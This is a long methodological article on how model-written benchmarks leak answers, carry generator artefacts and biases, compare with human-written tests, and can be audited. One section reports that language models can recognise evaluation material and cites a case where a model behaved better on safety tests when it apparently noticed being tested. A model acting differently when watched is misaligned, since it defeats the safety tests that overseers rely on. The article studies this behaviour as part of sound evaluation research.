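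Model-written questions seem to give away their answers quite often. In another part of MemGym, which asks about facts from past work on software bugs, 1,751 of 7,690 candidate questions (23%) failed a check for whether the question itself leaked the answer. Yao and colleagues also reject questions that copy identifiers from the source, such as a report's reference number. Identifiers let a simple keyword search go straight to the right document, even though they don't reveal the answer.

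Questions meant to need several documents can also be flawed because one document is enough to answer them. If the outage's start and end times are in separate documents, but one of them also gives the duration, a model can skip the other. Wang and colleagues give a model each supporting document alone and discard the question if the model can answer it from any one of them. Only 21 to 42% of their multi-step questions survived all the checks, and this check removed most of those that were discarded.

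### Stray facts, file names and leftover text

A stray fact is harder to find than a giveaway in the question because it could be anywhere in the collection. If the authors have a list of the facts, they can check each document for any it shouldn't contain, as *Summary of a Haystack* does. For the outage question, the list should include the duration as well as the two times, because a model that finds the duration in a document doesn't have to subtract.

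File names and other labels can give away the answer, and benchmark authors may overlook them because they don't think of them as part of the text. A pipeline may name each file after the facts used to write it. This helps with debugging, but it exposes those facts to any tested model that can list the files. Leftover prompt text can also give hints. If the generator begins its report with "Here is a report that does not mention the duration", that sentence reveals which detail the question is probably about.

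Sun and colleagues had to manually remove files with faulty metadata and control characters in their names. Folder names in EnterpriseRAG-Bench may be a less obvious clue. Twenty of its questions are about informal or off-topic documents, which the pipeline stores in folders with names such as "memes" and "misc-assets". An AI agent that could browse the folders found every correct document for these questions, while a search based on similarity of meaning found 75%. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the agent's skill at finding documents outside the main topics, but the folder names may also have helped. Renaming the folders would show how much. Real companies also have folders called "memes", so using such a name is a legitimate skill if the benchmark measures how well an agent navigates a company's files, but a shortcut if it measures how well the agent understands their contents.

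### What a new random seed cures

Sprague and colleagues argue that leakage of MuSR into training data is less of a concern because they can regenerate the benchmark. This works well against memorised answers, since a new seed changes the times, names and numbers. A regenerated set can also still measure the same thing. Liu and colleagues generated their version of 2WikiMultihopQA four times, and the search methods' scores stayed fairly stable.

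But a new seed goes through the same pipeline, so it will produce the same patterns. In MuSR's murder mysteries, for example, only the innocent suspect gets a "suspicious fact", such as a link to a gang. A model trained on the published mysteries could learn that the suspect with the gang link is innocent, and that would be true of every mystery from every seed. Removing the pattern would require changing the pipeline, for instance by giving both suspects a suspicious fact.

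If question templates hint at the answer or file names contain it, generating a new set with a new seed won't fix the problem. Likewise, if expired certificates cause most outages in one set because the program picks them most often, they will cause most outages in the next. A new seed may remove a stray fact that the generator added by chance, but it may also introduce others, so each new set needs all the checks again. The model can also still use real facts it already knows, unless the program changes those facts too.

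### How planted facts stand out

Even if nothing leaks, the writing style may show a model where to look. In the outage report, the planted facts include two exact times and the number 312, while much of the background is vague, such as a complaint that arrived "a few minutes later". A program that collected precise figures would find most of the answers. The restart at 02:50, which the generator invented, makes this harder because it is as specific as the planted facts. A strict verifier protects the answer key by rejecting every unsupported detail, but it would also remove the restart, which can make the shortcut easier.

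A model can also find facts by their position in the document. If the prompt always lists the number of customers last, the generator may often put it near the end of the report, and a model could learn to look there. Shuffling the list for each document is an easy way to prevent this.

A third clue is repeated wording. The prompt gives the cause as "an expired security certificate", and a question template based on the same table may use the same words as the report. A model can then find the right document by keyword search, without understanding it. Such overlap is more likely when a pipeline repairs a document by requiring the missing value exactly as written, as Zheng and colleagues do.

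Results from Sun and colleagues give some idea of how much wording matters. They wrote two kinds of question about single documents: basic ones, which share a moderate number of keywords with the document, and "semantic" ones, which are deliberately roundabout.

| Search method | Correct on basic questions | Correct on semantic questions |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 79% | 45% |
| Similarity of meaning | 50% | 33% |
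| Agent that browses files | 66% | 42% |

All three methods did worse on the roundabout questions, so these are probably harder in general. But keyword search lost 35 points, about twice as many as search by meaning, which suggests that wording shared between the questions and documents had been helping it. Keyword search still did best on both kinds of question. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models behind search by meaning have seen little company jargon. Some search models also prefer machine-written text, which can distort comparisons too.

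### Round numbers and "ACME"

Sun and colleagues also list several artefacts of their generator. When it had to invent arbitrary-looking values, it used familiar patterns. Timestamps, which computers often store as a count of seconds, clustered on neat values such as 123456789. Companies had names like "ACME", and figures lacked the irregularity of real data. The researchers consider these artefacts cosmetic but acknowledge that they might give search systems unintended clues.

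A generator that reuses names can make a benchmark easier or harder, depending on how the facts are planted. Suppose a program picks the names of the customers the answer depends on from a long list, while the generator makes up the rest and calls many of them ACME. The model being tested could then ignore every document about ACME. If the generator names all the customers, the same habit makes the test harder, because a search for one ACME finds dozens. Drawing every name, date and amount in all the documents, including the background ones, from the same lists avoids both problems.

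Real Slack discussions contain jokes, misunderstandings and interruptions, but the generated ones rarely leave their subject. Sun and colleagues point out that this has mixed effects on difficulty, since a search system has fewer obviously irrelevant documents to discard but less realistic noise to deal with. A focused conversation may also be easier to read once the system has found it, because almost every message is relevant.

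### MuSR's two simple rules

One way to check for a shortcut is to write a program that answers using only that shortcut. Sprague and colleagues did this for two of MuSR's three kinds of problem. For the murder mysteries, their program picks the suspect with the longest chapter. For the stories about moving objects, it picks the location that the story mentions most often.

| | Rule | Random guessing |
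|---|---|---|
| Murder mysteries: longest chapter | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Moving objects: most-mentioned location | 35.9% | 24.6% |

They describe both results as near random chance. That is true of the mysteries, where the rule did exactly as well as guessing. It is not true of the object stories. There are 256 questions, so guessing should get about 63 right, and the rule got 92. The standard error, which measures how much a guesser's score varies by luck, is

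√(0.246 × 0.754 / 256) ≈ 0.027, or 2.7 points.

The rule scores 11.3 points above chance, or about 4.2 standard errors. If the questions were independent, luck would produce a gap this large less than once in ten thousand tries. Questions about the same story are not fully independent, which weakens the evidence, but the standard error would have to more than double before luck became a reasonable explanation.

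The difference is also large compared with the models' scores. The rule beat four of the seven models that Sprague and colleagues tested, though all four are small by today's standards. GPT-4 scored 43.0% with a plain prompt, seven points more than the rule, and 60.9% when the prompt explained how to approach the problem. A score in the mid-thirties on these stories is therefore no evidence that a model can track who saw what.

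The rule probably works because the generator usually has to describe the scene at the correct location to explain what the person saw, which adds text about that location.

None of this shows that GPT-4 used the rule. Comparing its accuracy on the 92 questions that the rule gets right with its accuracy on the 164 that the rule gets wrong would help test this. A model that follows the story should do about equally well on both sets, while one that favors frequently mentioned places should do much better on the 92. The benchmark could also use stories selected so that the correct location is the most-mentioned one no more often than chance, or use 35.9% as its baseline instead of 24.6%.

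The result for the mysteries is reassuring only about chapter length. The rule would not detect the pattern of the suspicious facts, for example. With 250 mysteries, the standard error is about 3 points, so the test could also miss a slight tendency for murderers to have longer chapters.

### Other ways to expose shortcuts

A simple rule can find only the shortcut its author thought of. A high score on a no-document control reveals any leak that doesn't depend on the documents, even one nobody suspected. Suppose a model scores 80% with the documents and 30% without them. At least 50 points then depend on the documents. The other 30 are ambiguous, because the model may have read those answers even if it already knew them. Liu and colleagues use the difference between the two scores to measure how much a benchmark tests the use of documents.

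A control run without documents can't detect a stray fact, a revealing file name or a pattern in the writing, because the model sees none of them. Benchmark builders can test for these by deleting only the evidence from the collection. In the outage example, the tested model would get every document except the report. If it still answers 1 hour 51 minutes, and couldn't do so without any documents, something else in the collection must be revealing the answer. With the evidence gone, the correct response is to decline, so the test also shows whether the model makes up an answer.

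Xu and colleagues ran a similar check on their questions about software bugs by giving a model a record of work on an unrelated project instead of the right one. The model could still answer 2,290 of the 7,690 candidate questions (30%). An unrelated record is unlikely to contain the specific fact, so many of these answers were probably guesses based on how programmers usually do things. For questions with several steps, benchmark authors can delete one piece of evidence at a time. If a model can still answer with one piece missing, the question doesn't need every step.

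Shortcuts based on style need a different test, because deleting the evidence also deletes its style. Benchmark developers can have a second generator write new documents from the same hidden facts, keep the questions and answer key the same, and compare the scores. If a model does much worse on the new documents, it may have been relying on the first generator's style. The new documents need the same verification as the old ones, because otherwise the drop could mean that the second generator left out more facts.

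In a version of this test, Liu and colleagues reduced their documents to lists of simple facts and had new passages written from the lists. Accuracy stayed about the same. When they kept the names but changed which ones were connected, accuracy fell. This suggests that the models relied on the connections between facts rather than the exact wording. The result doesn't rule out reliance on patterns specific to one generator, because GPT-4o-mini produced all the generated sets.

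### Can models tell that the material is a test?

A model can't tell how long an outage lasted just by recognising that the report is artificial, so this recognition does little harm to a test of reading. It is a much bigger problem when a benchmark measures behaviour, such as whether a model protects private details in *POLAR-Bench* or repeats a false demand for payment in *Ground Truth First*. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, its score will overstate how careful it is in ordinary use.

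In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a group of people scored 0.92. Both did better on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks than on ordinary chats.

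These figures measure what models could do when asked to look for signs of a test, not how often they think about this unprompted or whether they then behave differently. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) has some evidence on both points. During safety tests, the model sometimes remarked that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some of the safety tests.

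Model-written documents can contain many such signs, including customers called ACME, timestamps like 123456789 and colleagues who never change the subject. Spencer places its false claims among ordinary messages in a benchmark that is mostly about memory, so the situation as a whole looks less like an attack, but the style of the messages may still look artificial. Authors could measure this by mixing generated emails with real ones and asking a model to sort them. They could then run the behaviour test twice, once with the original documents and once with the most obvious artefacts removed. If the model leaks more private details or repeats more false claims in the second run, its first score was probably too good.

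## Do the scores agree with those from human-written tests?

A model-written test can agree with a human-written one in three ways. Models may get similar scores on both, which means the tests are equally difficult. The tests may rank models in the same order, even if one is harder. Or the text itself may be similar. Someone choosing between two models needs the right order, while someone deciding whether a model is accurate enough to use needs the right score.

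Most studies that compare the two kinds of test used documents written by people and questions written by a model. They are direct evidence about text-first benchmarks, but weaker evidence about facts-first ones, where a model writes the documents and a program usually supplies the questions.

### Five models on two pairs of tests

In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo recreate parts of two reading tests. CondaQA tests whether a reader understands what a negative statement implies, and DROP tests reasoning about the numbers in a passage. People had written the original questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote new ones about passages from the same tests. One of the researchers removed invalid questions by hand. Three people then answered each remaining question, and the researchers kept those to which at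 least two gave the same answer.

| Tested model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

(CondaQA scores are the percentage of correct answers. DROP scores measure how far the words of an answer match the key, out of 100.)

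Every model scored higher on the generated versions of both tests. On DROP, scores rose by 17 to 24 points, and the five models stayed in the same order. On CondaQA, scores rose less, but the order changed, with GPT-4o moving from last to first.

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, measures how well two orders agree. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then

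ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's rank correlation (ρ) is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. On CondaQA, Llama drops from 1st to 3rd, GPT-4 Turbo from 2nd to 4th and Qwen from 4th to 5th, while o3-mini rises from 3rd to 2nd and GPT-4o from 5th to 1st. The squared differences are 4, 4, 1, 1 and 16, which add up to 26, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 26)/(5 × 24) = −0.3. On DROP, ρ is 1.

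Luck could explain much of the reshuffling on CondaQA, because the generated version has only 59 questions and about five of them separate first place from last. But the ranking also changes under a stricter score. CondaQA pairs each question with four versions of a passage, some of which change the answer, and the stricter score gives a model credit only if it answers correctly for all four. By this score, Llama came first on the human-written sets, with 51%, and last on the generated ones, with 36%. Each figure is based on just over 40 sets, so this evidence is only suggestive.

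The difficulty gap on DROP was measured against an unusually hard selection of human-written questions. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on them but 83.1 on 1,000 questions from DROP as a whole, close to its 84.8 on the generated questions. GPT-4 Turbo's questions may therefore be about as difficult as ordinary DROP questions. Gill and colleagues ruled out a scoring error but did not find out why their selection was so hard.

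On CondaQA, requiring two people to agree on the answer may have removed some of the harder generated questions. Only 25% to 38% of the questions from Gill and colleagues' early prompts were valid, so they had GPT-4 Turbo write eight questions for each passage and took the first that passed a series of checks. This raised validity to 73% for CondaQA and 89% for DROP, but they suspect it also favoured simple questions. A verifier's own ability similarly limits how hard a benchmark can be.

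People who judge the quality of generated questions may not notice that they are easier than human-written ones. Sixteen language researchers compared the two kinds without knowing which was which, and preferred the generated questions in five of six categories, mostly by small margins. Gill and colleagues think this is because the generated questions followed the instructions more literally than the human-written ones.

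### When the generated test is harder

Model-written questions can also be harder than human-written ones. *CoverSynth*, the method that spreads questions across the topics of a document collection, includes a comparison on RepLiQA, a collection of fictional documents with human-written questions. All nine search systems cited every document they needed on 91% of the human-written questions, but on only 12% of the generated ones. (The abstract gives the number of systems as 12, but the detailed results cover nine.)

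One reason for the gap is that 72 of the 100 generated questions need evidence from several documents, while each human-written question needs only a single passage. The measure also exaggerates the gap, because a question fails if any of 21 runs misses a single document. Even on average, though, the systems cited a much smaller share of the right documents for the generated questions (57% to 82%) than for the human-written ones (98% to 100%).

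On TechQA, a collection of technical support notes, the result depends on the measure. All nine systems cited every document on 50% of the human-written questions and 23% of the generated ones, so the generated questions look harder. But the best system was slightly better at finding the exact passages for the generated questions, scoring 0.52 out of 1, compared with 0.47 on the human-written ones.

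CoverSynth's pipeline plans questions that combine documents, and asks for a rewrite if a question shares too many words with its source. Gill and colleagues focused on validity instead, and used a much older generator. The two studies therefore can't show how much each difference matters, but they do show that model-written questions aren't always easy.

TechQA also shows that a human-written test is not always the better measure. In one agent setup, Haiku 4.5, the smallest of three Claude models, scored 0.47 on the human-written questions, ahead of Opus 5 (0.45) and Sonnet 5 (0.41). On the generated questions, Opus scored 0.52, Sonnet 0.46 and Haiku 0.39, which is the order most people would expect. As *CoverSynth* acknowledges, this doesn't prove that the generated test is right. But the human answer key also has a weakness. When Opus 5 read only the passages listed as evidence, it could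 answer 61% of the human-written questions and 72% of the generated ones.

### High correlations on tests of knowledge

The strongest evidence that generated tests rank models correctly comes from Majurski and Matuszek's *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025). They had 13 models write new questions about passages from 12 existing question sets. Because the documents were real, this again tests only the generated questions. When they pooled the multiple-choice questions written by five of these models, the ranking of the tested models had a rank correlation of 0.91 with their ranking on the human-written questions.

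With a single writer, the correlation depended heavily on which model was used, ranging from 0.25 for Llama 3.2 3B to 0.92 for Llama 4 Maverick. The writer's size was not the only factor. GPT-4.1 mini wrote questions so easy that every model scored near 100%, probably because it put too much detail into them. This made the models hard to tell apart, although the rank correlation was still 0.75.

For questions without answer options, the pooled correlation was only 0.61. This is a large drop, although Majurski and Matuszek write that their findings do not depend on the format. The drop matters for benchmarks that ask for free-form answers. A judge has to mark such answers, which adds another source of error.

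Models also changed the human-written questions. Many of the originals made sense only next to their passage, so Llama 4 Maverick rewrote them to stand alone, and a model wrote the wrong options for the multiple-choice versions. The questions Maverick wrote itself then agreed best with the human-written test. Its rewriting may have increased that agreement, but the overall results barely changed when two other models did the rewriting.

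Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues (2025) found even closer agreement in *YourBench*. They recreated seven subjects from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by having models write questions about a few Wikipedia pages on each. The new questions were harder than the originals, but the models' average scores across the subjects put them in the same order on both tests (a rank correlation of 1.00).

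Across 56 combinations of a model and a subject, the correlation was only 0.30. It is lower partly because of differences between subjects. If the new astronomy questions are much harder than the old ones and the new anatomy questions only slightly harder, the correlation falls even if every model keeps its rank within each subject. A separate correlation for each subject would avoid this problem. Without one, the perfect correlation supports using such a test to compare models overall, but not to decide which is best at anatomy.

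Both studies mainly measured what models already knew. MMLU gives models no documents to read, and Majurski and Matuszek had their questions rewritten so that models could answer without the passage. More capable models generally know more, so two reasonable tests of knowledge are likely to rank them similarly. A benchmark about an invented company tests whether a model can find and combine facts it has never seen, so a high correlation between knowledge tests is limited evidence about benchmarks that use hidden facts.

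### Search settings and language models

Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, tested systems that read documents. GPT-4o wrote questions and answers about four real collections: two based on Wikipedia and two containing a software company's documentation and sales material. Each collection also had about 100 human-written questions. For the company's material, these were real queries from users of its assistants, with answers corrected by an expert. The researchers used no verifier to filter the generated questions, because they wanted to know how the simplest method performs.

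They first kept the language model fixed and compared four search settings, such as retrieving one passage or ten. They then kept the settings fixed and compared five language models. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that rank in the same order on both tests minus the share that rank in opposite orders. In the CondaQA example, 4 of 10 pairs are in the same order and 6 are reversed, so τ is −0.2.

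The two tests mostly agreed on how search settings ranked. Across the four collections, τ averaged 0.84 when answers were scored by the short phrases they shared with the correct answer, and 0.67 when they were scored by similarity in meaning. Agreement was much lower for language models, and sometimes negative. A negative value means that a user relying on the generated test would have chosen the wrong model more often than not.

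The good agreement on search settings may partly reflect an easy comparison, because systems that retrieved more passages usually did better on both tests. The two tests barely agreed on one important measure, whether the most relevant passages come first in the search results (average τ of 0.08). The first passage was usually enough for the generated questions, so retrieving only one did little harm. Human questions were often vaguer, and the system with one passage did clearly worse on most of them.

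Van Elburg and colleagues suggest two reasons for the disagreement about language models. The generated questions were simpler and more specific, and GPT-4o may have written questions and answers in a style that suited its own responses. Style matters especially when answers are scored by shared words, because a correct answer in different words loses marks. But the rankings also diverged on measures that do not use the model-written answers, so the questions must have played a part. Style should matter less in a benchmark whose answers are names, dates and amounts. The exact values of τ are uncertain because each comparison has only four or five systems, and swapping one pair changes τ by 0.2 or more.

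### A test with model-written documents

In *SHELF*, a benchmark for sorting and finding library documents, Bommarito (2026) made a comparison closer to facts-first work. For the controlled part of the collection, a program first specifies each document's subject, genre, topics, audience, style, region and length. Language models write the documents from this specification, which also supplies the correct labels. Checks reject documents that miss their topics or state their own labels.

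Bommarito compared the SHELF results with those on two collections not written by a model: passages from the free online library Project Gutenberg, and catalogue records from university libraries. On subject tasks, models ranked in a similar order on SHELF and the other two collections. The scores themselves did not match, and Bommarito warns against using SHELF scores to estimate accuracy on a real catalogue.

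This is encouraging, but a document can leave out facts and still fit its subject label. A report on agriculture that is missing three of its facts is still obviously about agriculture, whereas the outage question becomes impossible to answer if the report leaves out one time. The tested systems were also mostly small models that convert text into numbers to compare meanings, and they ranged from early ones such as BERT to recent releases. The differences between these systems are large, which makes them easier to reproduce than the differences between this year's leading models.

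### Does a test favour the model that wrote it?

A company's competitors may reasonably worry that a benchmark written by its model will suit that model best. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) studied this, mainly with translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of several languages. All three models translated the texts, and the model that had written a text also marked its translations. The average ranks below are for translation into English from four languages with relatively little text online (Aymara, Bemba, Kurdish and Luo). A lower rank is better.

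| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model came first on its own test. Xu and colleagues measure this bias by taking a model's rank on its own test and subtracting its average rank on the other two, so a negative number means the model does better on its own test. For Gemini, the result is 1.22 − (1.51 + 1.46)/2, or about −0.26.

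Each model both wrote the texts and marked the translations, so the table combines two possible causes. The researchers also measured the two separately. In one version, the models wrote the texts and an unrelated program scored the translations. In another, people had written the texts and the models only marked the translations.

| The model's role | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes only | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
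| Marks only | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Writes and marks | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

Writing the texts gave each model some advantage, but less than marking did. Xu and colleagues state that writing alone can change which model comes first, but the reversed rankings they present come from tests where the model both wrote the texts and did the marking. The two biases don't simply add together. For Gemini and GPT, marking alone gave a larger bias than writing and marking together, though the marking-only test used different texts.

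The likely cause is repetition. When the models wrote in Aymara or Bemba, each relied on its own narrow set of patterns, and 22% of Gemini's texts repeated the same phrases. Gemini was better than the other models at cleaning up its own repetitive texts as it translated them. When the researchers kept only the 50 most varied of each model's 200 texts, the writing bias shrank for all three models, and Claude's disappeared.

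When the models wrote in English, the writing bias was close to zero, between −0.08 and 0.05. Most facts-first benchmarks are in English, and many have a program compare the answers with the key, so they avoid the two conditions that produced the strongest bias. This is an inference from translation, though, and a model might find facts more easily in prose that resembles its own even if it has no advantage in translating it.

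The CondaQA scores show no simple advantage for the writer either. GPT-4 Turbo gained only 3 points on the questions it had written, while GPT-4o gained 14 and o3-mini 11. These three models, all from OpenAI, also had no consistent advantage over Llama, which gained less than a point on CondaQA but more than any of them on DROP.

In *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025) tested whether model-written test data favours some search systems over others. They used the results of a 2023 contest in which systems searched real passages. People had written 51 of the queries, GPT-4 had written 18, and an older model, T5, had written 13. Human experts and GPT-4 had both labelled which passages were relevant to each query. The researchers grouped the search systems by whether they used GPT, T5, both or neither, and estimated how much each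 factor affected the scores.

GPT-4's labels generally raised scores by 0.21 on NDCG, a standard measure of search quality where 1 is perfect. Systems that used GPT gained a further 0.02, which is too little to distinguish from zero. On MAP, another measure, the general rise was 0.07 and GPT systems gained a further 0.03, so the bias towards them was about half as large as the general rise. Systems that combined GPT with T5 lost 0.03 instead, which a simple bias towards related models does not explain.

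These estimates concern GPT-4's labels. In plots of the results, GPT systems also appear to do better on GPT-4's queries, but the statistical model does not estimate that effect, and 18 queries are too few to show whether it is real. Labelling real passages is a form of judging, so the study gives more reason to worry about model-made answer keys than about model-written documents.

### Search systems that prefer machine-written text

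Some search systems favour machine-written text whichever model wrote it, a tendency known as source bias. Bommarito cites research which found that neural retrievers, search systems that use a trained model to compare texts, rank model-written text well above equivalent human text.

Neural retrievers' preference for model-written text causes the most trouble in a mixed collection. If a model-written outage report sits among thousands of real emails, a neural retriever may rank it near the top partly because a machine wrote it, so the system looks better than it would on a real report. If the evidence is real and only the distractors are model-written, the same preference ranks the distractors higher, and neural retrievers look worse. Keyword search does not have this trained preference, so comparisons between the two methods can be misleading in either direction.

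Source bias may persist even when models wrote every document and there is no human text to rank lower. A retriever could still be biased toward one model's prose over another's, and it may work less well when the user's real documents were written by people. Bommarito, whose collection contains documents by 25 models, acknowledges that source bias may affect SHELF's rankings by an unknown amount.

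### Do artefacts affect every system equally?

If the flaws in a model-written test add the same amount to every score, the scores may be wrong but comparisons between systems remain fair. A common defence of these tests assumes that the flaws affect all systems equally. Suppose system A would score 70 on a human-written test and system B 65. If the model-written test adds 10 points to both, A still leads by 5. If it adds 3 points to A and 10 to B, B leads by 2. The order changes only if the weaker system's gain exceeds the stronger one's by more than the original gap.

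Rahmani and colleagues conclude that bias matters more for absolute scores than for comparisons, and their MAP results show how this can happen. With human labels and other factors held constant, systems that combined GPT and T5 led GPT-only systems by 0.14. GPT-4's labels helped the GPT-only systems and hurt the combined ones, but the original gap was large enough that the combined systems still led by 0.08.

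Gemini, GPT and Claude each wrote and marked a Bemba translation test for three weaker open-weight models, and all three tests put those models in the same order because the gaps between them were large. Model-written tests can also plausibly rank systems correctly when the systems share most of their parts, like the search settings that van Elburg and colleagues compared. There, the same language model wrote every answer, so a question style that suited it helped all four systems.

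Generated benchmarks are least reliable for comparing models of similar ability, which is where people most need a benchmark. The leading models are often within a few points of each other, and on CondaQA, scores were 0.4 to 14.3 points higher on generated questions than on human-written ones. Even questions that are easier for every model by the same amount can hide differences if they push scores towards the maximum, as GPT-4.1 mini's easy questions did.

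The defence also fails when systems work in different ways. In EnterpriseRAG-Bench, keyword search lost twice as many points as search by meaning when the questions stopped sharing words with the documents. An artefact that repeats the planted wording would therefore help keyword search much more than search by meaning.

Rewriting the documents with other generators can expose shortcuts and show whether the tested systems keep the same ranking. SHELF's controlled documents suit this because 15 models wrote them from shared specifications. If the ranking holds across all 15, no single generator's style can explain it, although habits that all the generators share could still affect it. Even with a perfectly stable ranking, a hospital or bank would not know how often a system will be wrong on its own documents.

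### How similar is the text?

EnterpriseRAG-Bench documents on the same topic resemble each other about as much as its developers' own company documents do, but those on different topics are too alike. Picking the right report from several on the same project may therefore be about as hard as in real life, at least for a search system that relies on similarity of meaning.

The comparison uses averages of a single similarity score from one company, which do not measure whether the documents contain realistic mistakes, contradictions or gaps. Two archives could have the same score even if every fact in one were easy to find and half the facts in the other were out of date. The scores are more useful for detecting that an archive is too repetitive than for showing that it is realistic.

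Generated questions can be shorter or longer than human-written ones. GPT-4 Turbo's questions for CondaQA averaged 18 words, compared with 27 for the human-written ones. But Majurski and Matuszek found that most models wrote longer questions than people did, and Rahmani and colleagues found that generated search queries were longer than real ones. Generated questions were often easier in both cases, so matching the length of human questions won't necessarily match their difficulty. Vagueness may matter more, because people who ask a company's assistant for help don't know what the relevant document contains, whereas a model is given the document when it writes the question.

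Benchmark designers sometimes want text that differs from real documents. In libraries, subject and genre tend to go together, so a model could guess a document's subject from its style. SHELF draws the two independently, which produces documents that are rare in libraries, such as professional sermons about networks and biotechnology. These make it possible to test whether a model has recognised the subject or only the kind of writing.

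## How can the finished benchmark be audited?

A paper on a new benchmark may report that every document passed the verifier. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the verifier passes faulty documents, which developers can measure directly.

### Planting faults to test the verifier

The test starts with documents that a person has read and found faithful. Developers make several copies of each, put one fault in each copy, and count how many copies the verifier passes. For the outage report, one copy might leave out the number of customers, another might give it as 321, and a third might add that some payments kept failing until 04:30. The share of faulty copies that pass is the false-accept rate, f. Developers also run the verifier on the unaltered originals to measure s, the share of faithful documents that pass.

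*DOCOPS* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) is a good example to follow, although its verifiers are programs and the files they check come from AI agents. In each of its 210 tasks, an agent edits spreadsheets, slides or other office files, and a program specific to that task checks the result. The researchers took 36 edited files that both a human auditor and the program had accepted, and damaged each in five ways.

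| Planted fault | Caught |
|---|---|
| Wrong content | 35 of 36 |
| Damaged structure, such as a broken table | 33 of 36 |
| Change to something the agent should have left alone | 34 of 36 |
| Output file deleted | 36 of 36 |
| File corrupted so that it cannot be opened | 36 of 36 |

The programs caught 174 of 180 planted faults, or 97%. Missing and unreadable files are very easy to detect, and without those two types the programs caught 102 of 108, or 94%. An overall rate depends on the mix of faults, so developers should report the rate for each type. They should also check that each planted fault is really a fault, because one of the six missed changes affected only how a worksheet was displayed, which was irrelevant to the task.

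Jiang and colleagues also had a doctoral student judge 128 of the programs' decisions on files that agents had produced. The student agreed with 122 of them and found three false accepts and three false rejects. In one false accept, the agent had put the slides in the right order but changed their dimensions, which the program did not check. In one false reject, the agent had correctly removed a blank page, but the program expected a particular kind of page break.

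Agreement of 95% is not enough to calculate the false-accept rate, which also depends on how many of the 128 files were faulty. The programs passed about 5% of the faulty files if there were 64, but 20% if there were only 15. Developers can avoid this problem by planting a known number of faults.

Natural faults may be harder to catch than planted ones. A program can easily change 312 to 321, but the faults that people found in DRBENCHER were often subtler, such as a compound "found in" an organism becoming one that the organism produces. The planted set should therefore include faults copied from rejected drafts and human reviews.

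This matters because developers can use f and s to estimate how many accepted documents are faulty. If a share r of first drafts passed, the share that was faithful is

p = (r − f) / (s − f)

For the hard facts in the earlier example, half the drafts passed, so p = (0.5 − 0.2)/(0.95 − 0.2) = 0.4, and by the false-accept formula, 24% of accepted documents are faulty. If the planted faults were too easy to catch and f was measured as 5% instead of 20%, the same calculation would give a faulty share of only 5%.

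Planted faults can also help developers choose a second verifier. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested how well models could find 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude, without a list of what to look for. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not clearly better than two reviews by the other company's model, so the gain may come from that model's ability rather than from combining different models.

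Song also excluded 14 reviews that had crashed or returned unreadable output, which the original scoring had counted as finding no errors. A benchmark pipeline needs a rule for such cases, because a document could pass unchecked if its verifier crashes and reports no errors.

### Checking in both directions

Planted faults measure the verifier, but developers can also audit the documents themselves. A two-sided audit measures what share of the given facts appear in the text (recall) and what share of the text's claims were given (precision). Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, used such an audit on hospital notes that language models had reworded:

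precision = claims in the new note that the original supports / all claims in the new note

recall = claims in the original that the new note supports / all claims in the original

Gemini 2.5 Pro split the notes into short statements with one piece of information each. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged whether the other version of the note supported each statement. The audit covered 25 notes and more than 10,000 statements.

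| Rewording model and notes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, all 25 notes | 90% | 59% |
| Llama, the five longest notes | 90% | 31% |
| Llama, the same five in short chunks | 87% | 79% |
| Mistral, all 25 notes | 97% | 81% |
| Mistral, the five longest notes | 96% | 72% |
| Mistral, the same five in short chunks | 94% | 78% |

Both are small models from 2024, so current generators should do much better. But the results show why an audit needs both measures. Llama's precision was as high on the long notes as on the full set, although it lost more than two thirds of the long notes' content. Rewording the notes in chunks of about 150 words recovered much of the detail but lowered precision, because the model worked without the rest of the note and filled gaps with guesses.

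In a facts-first benchmark, recall is easier to measure than precision because the hidden facts are already listed. By one count, the outage report makes 12 claims and the table contains five of them, so its precision is 42%, even though the report is faithful. As with the strict checks described earlier, only additions that could change an answer should count as faults. Precision also depends on how finely a model splits the text. In the prompt for the clinical notes, one sentence about a dense area in part of the lung becomes five statements, so a mistake in one sentence can count several times.

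One of the researchers also read a sample of the errors. The most common error was misreading context, such as changing a likely diagnosis to a confirmed one. In other cases, a blood pressure reading became a breathing rate, or a current smoker became a former one. Errors like these would make good planted faults because each keeps most of the original words.

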